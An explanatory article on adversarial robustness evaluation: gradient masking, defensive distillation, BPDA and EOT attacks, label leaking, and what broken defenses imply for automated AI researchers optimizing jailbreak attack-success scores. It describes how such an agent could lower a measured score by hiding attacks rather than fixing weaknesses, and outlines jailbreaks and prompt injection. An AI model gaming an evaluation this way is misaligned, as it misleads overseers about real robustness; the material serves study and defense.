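# Static-attack evaluations and gradient masking: what broken defenses imply for automated research on robustness scores

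## Adversarial examples, attack success rates and adaptive attackers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could make a neural network misclassify every image they tried by changing it in a barely visible way. Researchers have proposed defenses ever since. They usually test a defense by attacking it and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which the attack works under stated rules. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing a defense soon turned out to be wrong, and they blamed much of this on how hard defenses are to evaluate.

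The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on the photograph with and without the noise. GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the figure as reprinted in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

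Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every shift raises the sum, for a total increase of εmn. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 150,000 inputs (invented but plausible numbers), the sum rises by 10.5, although each change is too small to see. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

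Random noise has no such effect, because its shifts mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and his colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. So a random test can miss a weakness that an attacker would find at once. Carlini and his co-authors give the extreme example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

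### The threat model and the worst case

No model resists an attacker who may do anything, such as replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. A defense therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker has. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and compute its gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs.

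For images, the usual limit on the attacker is a norm bound, which caps the size of the change under some measure of distance. The most common version caps each pixel separately. With a bound of 8/255, each color value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8. The slides for a talk by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* give an example of a good claim, one that anyone can try to refute: 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the L2 distortion (the straight-line distance between two images) is below 5 and the attacker has white-box knowledge.

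Real attackers don't have to stay within such a bound, and Carlini and his co-authors call the norm-bounded model highly limited. They still defend it, arguing that a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum:

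$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input and y is its correct label, drawn together from the data distribution 𝒟. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The model's weights are θ. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability, and 𝔼 is an average over inputs. To attack a model is to solve the inner maximum, so for each input the attacker looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. Training a robust model means solving the whole problem, in which the defender looks for weights that keep the average of these highest losses low.

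Robust accuracy replaces the loss with a plain right or wrong. If f(x) is the label that the model gives to x, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 only if the model is right for every allowed change δ, so a single δ that causes an error makes it 0. There are far too many possible δ to check each one, and Carlini et al. note that computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the inputs for which it finds no δ that causes an error.

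### One step and many steps: FGSM and PGD

Both standard attacks on images use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how steeply the loss would rise if that pixel's value went up a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, uses only the direction for each pixel and takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

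The symbol ∇ₓ stands for that gradient, sgn turns each of its entries into +1 or −1, and ε is the norm bound. The attack takes one gradient computation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it drove the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The method finds the true worst case for a linear classifier with two classes, but for a nonlinear classifier it only estimates the worst case from the slope at a single point. Carlini and his co-authors stress that its inventors meant it to demonstrate linearity, not to serve as a strong test of a defense.

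Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the point reached after t steps, and α is the step size, normally much smaller than ε. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point inside it. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that moves in the same direction four times in a row reaches its limit and stays there until the gradient changes sign. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points inside the allowed set.

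To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and his colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they allowed that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss. The conjecture applies only when the attack is well tuned and the gradients are usable. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD with a fixed step size can badly overestimate robustness. Some defenses also produce gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

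### Why a measured rate is only a lower bound

An attack that changes an input's label within the rules proves that the input is vulnerable. If the attack fails, a different search or different settings might still succeed. The ASR of any attack is therefore at most that of the best possible attacker, and measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the real figure. For this reason, *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image defenses, invites outside attacks on its entries to reach the "best available upper bound on the true robust accuracy".

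Take 100 test inputs, numbered 1 to 100, that a defended model classifies correctly when nobody attacks. The numbers are invented.

| Attack | Inputs it breaks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack A | 1–3 | 3% |
| Static attack B | 3–7 | 5% |
| A and B together | 1–7 | 7% |
| Adaptive attack | 5–96 | 92% |
| All three together | 1–96 | 96% |

A researcher who stopped after the first two attacks could report robust accuracy of 93%, when the real figure is at most 4%. An attacker can use whichever method works, so an input should count as broken if any allowed attack breaks it. Averaging the ASRs of the three attacks instead gives about 33%, which doesn't reflect what an attacker could achieve. Croce and Hein score their set of four attacks by counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds, and Carlini and his co-authors recommend this approach generally, finding the best attack for each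 input before averaging over inputs. The adaptive attack missed four inputs that the cruder attacks broke, so its 92% ASR also understated how many inputs could be broken.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same ordering for language models. If s(a, x) is 1 when attack a works on input x and 0 otherwise, and 𝒜 is the set of available attacks, then

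$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a,x)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[s(a,x)\right]$$

The attacker chooses a method for each input on the left side (96% in the example) and one method for all inputs on the right side (92%). Adding attacks to 𝒜 can raise either side but cannot lower either one.

The bound applies to the inputs tested, and a small sample adds statistical error. It is valid only if the evaluator does not count failed attacks as successes and the attack stays within the threat model. For example, if a defense is claimed to be robust up to an L2 distance of 1.5, a successful attack that uses a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

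### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is an attack, or a set of attack inputs, that the evaluator chooses before testing the defense and does not change in response to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. In one early chatbot defense, for example, developers appended a short instruction that switched web browsing off, and attackers soon learned to add one that switched it back on. A list of older attack prompts would not have contained that instruction.

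Off-the-shelf optimizers such as PGD fall partway between static and adaptive attacks. PGD computes new inputs for every model, but with default settings it takes no account of how the defense works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) does not count generic optimizers with small budgets as adaptive. Holding back part of a fixed collection of attacks for the final test doesn't help either. As the slides by Athalye and colleagues put it, "A 'hold out' set is not an adaptive attack". Held-out examples show whether a defense copes with more attacks of a familiar kind, but an attacker who has studied the defense has every reason to try another kind. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) said that adaptive attacks had become the de facto standard for evaluating image defenses, but found that typical adaptive evaluations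 were still incomplete.

The case for letting the attacker study the defense is much older than machine learning. In 1883, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second held that a system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern reading, in which security depends only on the choice of key and everything else is treated as public. It also gives Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system".

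Applied to machine learning, the principle still allows some secrets. Carlini and his co-authors accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. They accept random numbers that the defense draws afresh for every input, provided the attacker knows their distribution, but not a single fixed random vector added to every output, which an attacker can recover by subtraction. By the same reasoning, Nasr and his colleagues give the attacker a large computing budget, because a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way that a cipher is.

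### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most work on attacks against language models studies jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. The attacker is the user, acting against the developer's intent. In a prompt injection, someone attacks the user by hiding instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. These instructions divert the model from the user's task, for example to send private files to a stranger.

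The threat model for text differs considerably from the one for images. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) notes that researchers almost never bound the attack, so the attacker can use any text, whether or not it resembles an original input. Gradients also help less because text is discrete, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. The paper reports that people working by hand are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, which was not true for images.

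Success is also harder to define. A label can be checked against an answer key, but whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgment. Evaluators usually leave that decision to a judge, a model or rule that determines whether the attack succeeded. The experiments in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) are typical. An attacking model gets up to ten tries at each harmful behavior, a classifier reads the replies, and the ASR is the share of behaviors on which the classifier confirms a success. A model that refused every request would get the best possible ASR, zero, so the evaluation also records how many harmless requests the defended model refuses.

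Using a judge also weakens the guarantee that measured ASR is a lower bound. Missed successes only lower the measured rate further, but harmless replies misclassified as harmful can raise it above the true rate. Nasr and his colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### What an automated researcher optimizes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that propose a training method, run it, read the score and try again, a process they call hill-climbing. For jailbreaks, the score came from harmful requests wrapped in three kinds of attack: an adversarial suffix, a roleplay persona and a semantic rewrite. Across their experiments, hill-climbing on a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalized.

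For any such score, and leaving the judge's errors aside,

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{worst-case ASR} - \text{gap}$$

where the gap is the share of targets that some allowed attack would break and the attacks in the test do not. A new method can lower the measured ASR by making the model harder to break. It can also lower it by widening the gap, so that the successful attacks still exist and the test no longer finds them. An agent with instructions to lower the ASR gets the same credit in both cases, and the open question is how often its progress would consist of a wider gap.

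## How gradient masking hides adversarial examples from an attack

A defense can widen that gap by making the model's gradients useless. FGSM and PGD use only the slope of the model's loss, so both fail when that slope is zero, random or misleading, however close the nearest adversarial example is. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) named this effect gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their example was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training image. A small change to the input usually doesn't change which image is most similar, so the label stays the same. The output therefore has no slope for an attack to follow, even though it jumps to another label somewhere nearby.

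### Attacking through a copy

Papernot and colleagues also described an attack that needs only labels from its target, not gradients. The attacker collects a few images, such as ten of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a separate network, the substitute, on those labels. The attacker next shifts each image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, has the target label the shifted images, and retrains the substitute. After a few rounds, the substitute's class boundaries roughly match the target's. The attacker can then run FGSM on the substitute, whose gradients the attacker can compute, and send the resulting images to the target. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the images made this way.

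This works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Masking removes the target's gradients but doesn't move its class boundaries, which the substitute can learn from labels alone. The paper reports testing the attack on defensive distillation, one of the two most successful defenses of the time. FGSM failed when the attackers ran it on the distilled network itself, but succeeded at every setting of the defense tested when they ran it on an undistilled substitute.

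### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another, and its original purpose was to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defense by giving both networks the same size. The method depends on the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which converts the raw score of each class, called a logit, into a probability:

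$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T is a constant called the temperature, which is normally 1. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image, for example 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels, and sets T back to 1 before deploying the second network.

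The argument for the defense came from differentiating the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = \frac{p_i}{T}\sum_l p_l\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x}\right)$$

For fixed logits, a higher T makes this derivative smaller, so the output should react less to small changes in the input. The inventors expected the lower sensitivity to stay in the weights after T returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

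Their measurements seemed to confirm it. The attack made large changes to a few pixels, at most 112 per image, to produce a chosen wrong label. They ran it 900 times on each network, trying all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Training temperature | ASR on MNIST | ASR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
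| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. At temperature T = 100, the gradients almost disappeared. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped FGSM.

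The derivation assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. The training loss depends on the logits z only through z/T, so a network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual to reach the same probabilities. The logits stay large when T goes back to 1. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

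Two classes are enough to show what this does to an attack. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the wrong one's. At T = 1 the loss and its gradient are

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_x L = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

With a margin of 2, the fraction in front of ∇ₓm is 0.12, and the attacker gets a usable gradient. Distillation at T = 100 raises the margin to about 200, which shrinks the fraction to roughly e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the fraction to zero. The margin's own gradient is a hundred times larger, but its product with the fraction is still zero, so FGSM has no gradient sign to use and PGD stays at its starting point.

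The distilled network has the same adversarial examples at T = 1 as at T = 100, because the predicted label is the class with the largest logit, and dividing every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. Only the gradients differ, so an attacker who has the weights can divide the logits by 100 and then run the attack as usual.

Carlini and Wagner did this and made two other small changes to the original attack. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network, but they warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

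The few-pixel attack existed in two versions, and both failed on distilled networks for different reasons, neither related to robustness. The defense's inventors had used the version that takes gradients of the softmax output, which fails because of the rounding. The other version takes gradients of the logits and avoids the rounding, but it counts every logit equally. It may therefore reject a useful pixel because the pixel also raises the logit of a class with no chance of being chosen from −100 to −80, which doesn't affect the outcome. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes this mistake do much more harm to the attack.

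A longer paper replaced the attack altogether. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest change that brings the following quantity down to zero:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z(x′) is the vector of logits and t is the label that the attacker wants. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit for t, so the attack succeeds once the difference is no longer positive. The formula has no softmax, so nothing rounds to zero. A κ above 0 makes the search continue until the logit for t exceeds every other logit by at least κ. With this objective, the attack found adversarial examples for every image tested on distilled networks, under each of three distance measures.

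Distillation did move adversarial examples slightly farther from the original inputs. The average L2 change needed to reach a random wrong label rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which the paper calls marginal. Higher temperatures did not increase the distance further, as the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05 on MNIST. A person or automated researcher choosing T by the scores in the table would have seen steady progress up to T = 100, but almost all of it was a widening gap between measured and worst-case ASR.

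The same paper also broke the defense without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples on an undefended network and transferring them to the distilled one. Transfer between two ordinary networks approached 100% once κ reached about 20, while transfer to the distilled network required κ = 40. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work again, and the paper could not explain why, so vanishing gradients do not fully explain the effect of distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposed a revised variant, accepted that attackers could evade the original.

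### Shattered gradients

Distillation masks gradients as a side effect of training. Other defenses are designed in a way that makes masking unavoidable, and Athalye and colleagues called these cases obfuscated gradients. They excluded models that learn during training to point their gradients the wrong way. Of the nine defenses they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which they sorted into three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), which reached similar conclusions at about the same time, lists much the same causes. A defender can remove gradients, make them too small or add noise to them, on purpose or by accident.

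A shattered gradient is one that doesn't exist or is wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step. The simplest example is input quantization, which rounds every pixel to one of a few levels and is meant to erase small adversarial changes. With eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.55 rounds to 4/7 (0.571). The rounded value stays the same until the original pixel passes 0.643, then jumps to 5/7 (0.714). Between jumps the rounded value is constant, so its derivative is zero. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by that zero, so the attacker can't use the result to choose how to change the pixel.

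The remedy that Athalye and his colleagues devised is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A gradient computation has two halves, a forward pass that evaluates the model and a backward pass that works out the slopes. BPDA runs the real defense forward and substitutes a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step on the way back. Since rounding changes a pixel only slightly, the identity function, whose derivative is 1, will do as the stand-in. If g is the rounding step, f is the classifier and x̂ is the current input, then

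$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose the loss rises by 3 for each unit of increase in the rounded pixel, and the attacker may move the pixel by up to 0.1 in steps of 0.02. The true derivative is zero, so an attack that follows it leaves the pixel at 0.55. BPDA uses a slope of 3 instead, so the pixel moves up. The loss does not change for the first four steps, but on the fifth the pixel reaches 0.65 and rounds up to 0.714, and the loss rises by 0.43. The attack finds this increase by following the approximate slope, even though that slope is wrong at every point.

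Athalye and his colleagues attacked a defense that used several input transformations, including quantization. The defense's proposers had reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for the strongest transformations. BPDA with the identity function defeated quantization and JPEG compression. Two other transformations were also random, so the attackers combined BPDA with averaging over the randomness. They reduced the strongest defense to 0% accuracy and made the model output their chosen label every time.

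Some defenses need a stand-in other than the identity function. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The stand-in for this encoding replaces each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp. In the defense's original evaluation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% with a bound of 0.031 per pixel, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

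The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and his colleagues used it in both directions, which meant attacking a smoothed copy of the defense, the attack was many times weaker or failed completely.

Accidental numerical instability can also shatter gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found a defense that passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic. On a computer, this step made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defense.

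### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an input. One of them resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. The gradient an attacker computes is correct for one size and position, but the defense will use different ones next time.

The attacker's real aim is a change that works on average over the defense's random choices. Expectation over transformation (EOT) computes the gradient of that average. Let t be a random transformation drawn from the distribution 𝒯:

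$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws n transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each and takes the mean. Suppose that for some pixel the noise in each draw is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation three times the true slope. A single draw gives the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging 10 draws cuts that to about 15%, and averaging 100 to less than 0.1%.

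The resizing defense has about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its proposers attacked a small fixed set of them, measured 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials. An attacker does not need to try every combination, because averaging gradients over a moderate sample is accurate enough.

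A defense can combine several types of gradient masking. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, and its original evaluation used only single-step attacks. Later attackers got useful gradients by using ten random draws per step, but they also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Their attack then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a perturbation bound of 0.031.

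Averaging gradients also works against some defenses that involve no randomness. k-Winners-Take-All is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the input changes which outputs are kept. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss and found small plateaus separated by jumps, with each gradient valid only on its own plateau. They averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image to find the slope of the loss over a wider area. Their attack reduced accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0% for the defense alone, and from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% for the defense with adversarial training.

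### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The remaining type of gradient masking comes from very long computations. Some defenses clean up an image in many repeated steps before classifying it, and each step multiplies the gradient by some factor as it passes back through. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it almost 200 million times.

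Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short vector z into a realistic image. To classify an input, the defense searches by gradient descent for the z whose image G(z) is closest to that input, and classifies G(z) instead. This should remove any adversarial pattern, because the generator has learned to produce only normal-looking digits.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the long computation through reparameterization. If g is the cleaning step, the attacker writes the input as x = h(z), with a differentiable h chosen so that

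$$g(h(z)) = h(z)\quad\text{for all } z$$

Cleaning such an input does nothing, so the attacker can drop g and differentiate f(h(z)), which contains no loop. Against Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself. The attacker looks for a z that solves

$$\min_z\; \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original x. The second falls as the classifier gets closer to an error, and c sets the balance between them. On MNIST this search always succeeded, so the generator can evidently produce adversarial examples. The search needed less than one and a half times the distortion that fools an undefended classifier.

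That result defeats an ideal Defense-GAN, whose search always finds the closest image. The actual program searches imperfectly and moved the adversarial images to slightly different ones, so the attack failed. BPDA worked against the actual program only 45% of the time, so this defense was only partly broken. The attackers also used BPDA on PixelDefend, which cleans images pixel by pixel with a generative model, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%.

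### Warning signs of a failed attack

Each remedy depends on someone noticing that the gradients are useless. Athalye and his colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspicious. Most of them rest on one fact. If the set of changes 𝒮₁ lies inside a larger set 𝒮₂, then

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_1} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_2} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

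An attacker with more options, knowledge or steps cannot do worse than one with less, as long as it searches well. If it does worse in tests, its search has missed adversarial examples.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failed attack |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative attacks | Many steps give the attacker more power than one, so the iterative search has probably become stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack |
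| Unbounded attacks stay below 100% success | With no limit on the change, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A search that follows useful slopes should not lose to 100,000 blind guesses |
| A larger distortion bound does not raise success | The larger bound still permits every change that the smaller one permits |

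Several of these signs were already visible in the defenders' own results. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. Defense-GAN's designers ran an attack with no limit on distortion, and it fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. Papernot and colleagues also found that a transferred attack succeeded more often than a direct one (39% of images versus 10%) against a network they had trained on weak FGSM examples.

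Carlini and colleagues also give a limit on accuracy that holds for any image classifier. If an attacker may change every pixel by half of the full range, they can turn any image into the same solid gray, and no model can then do better than guessing. If a defense's measured accuracy is still high at that distortion, the evaluation is faulty.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a later attempt to automate such diagnoses, adds that although a single step should do somewhat worse than many steps, it should not do much worse than other attacks. A large shortfall suggests that the gradient at the starting point gives a poor direction.

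A warning sign of gradient masking shows that an attack missed adversarial examples it should have found. It does not by itself show how robust the model is, since a bug in the attack code could produce the same pattern. The evaluator has to fix the attack and measure robustness again.

### Why a clean result proves nothing

The signs compare attacks with one another, and none of them compares an attack with the true worst case. Suppose that the best possible attack on a model would succeed on 90% of inputs. An evaluator measures 3% with random sampling, 6% with transferred examples, 10% with FGSM and 15% with PGD, and PGD's success rate climbs smoothly to 100% as the bound grows. These results are all in the expected order, yet PGD falls 75 percentage points short of the best possible attack. Athalye and his colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues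 offer a longer checklist that includes most of these tests. They say that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defenses do not.

The black-box attacks used for comparison have weaknesses too. Many estimate a slope from changes in the model's reported confidence, and a defense that rounds its confidence values can stop them along with the white-box attacks. Carlini and his co-authors wrote in 2019 that randomized models defeated the best gradient-free attacks of the time. The success of transferred examples depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. In each case the black-box attack does worse than the white-box one, as expected,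 whether or not the model is robust.

An attack can also fail when the gradients are good enough, because it optimizes the wrong objective. Tramèr and his colleagues examined a detector that adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if its logits shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The designers had tried PGD with EOT, and their evaluation showed no clear signs of a problem, partly because it reported little beyond the detection rates.

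The detector was picking up habits of the standard attacks. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which produces examples with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop right at the class boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Ordinary images do neither. The new attack therefore took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and used PGD to give the altered input x′ the same logits:

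$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

The attack fooled the classifier every time, but the detector caught 17% of the examples. When EOT was applied to the new objective, the detector caught none, even though it mistakenly rejects some ordinary images.

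## Training experiments in which models learned to defeat one fixed attack

Input quantization and Defense-GAN mask gradients because of a step their designers built in. Masking can also appear without such a step during adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. At each update, the training program attacks the current network, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack's formula is fixed, but the images it produces depend on the weights, so gradient descent can lower the loss by making the network more robust or by making the attack weaker.

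A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose an attacker may change an input by any amount d from 0 to 1, and the loss is

$$L(d) = 4d(1-d)$$

The loss is 0 at d = 0 and d = 1, and it peaks at 1 when d = 0.5. The slope at d = 0 is positive (4), so FGSM takes one full step to d = 1, where the loss is 0. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches the peak after five steps and stops there because the slope is zero.

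Suppose a second network's loss is 0.2d. A full step again lands at d = 1, which is now the true worst case, with a loss of 0.2. The second network's worst-case loss is a fifth of the first's, but training against the full step would favor the first network because its loss under that attack is 0.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet and replaced half of the images in each batch with attacked versions. After training with FGSM, the network correctly classified 76.6% of ordinary test images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had changed within a bound of 8/255, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

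They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each change, and a single step changes the image so predictably that a network can learn to recognize the label from the added pattern. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not use the correct label. They recommended a one-step attack that pushes each image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. A network trained and tested with this attack scored 77.3% on ordinary images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

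Removing the leak did not make the network robust. A network trained with the recommended attack had 74.5% accuracy under that attack at a bound of 8/255, but an iterative version cut its accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Under a second iterative attack, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 26.4%.

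Higher accuracy on attacked images than on ordinary ones is an obvious warning sign of label leaking, but labels can also leak when accuracy on attacked images is lower. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM and found label leaking on 79 of the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

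### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training can fail even when no labels leak. Such training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,\,x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\,y)\big]$$

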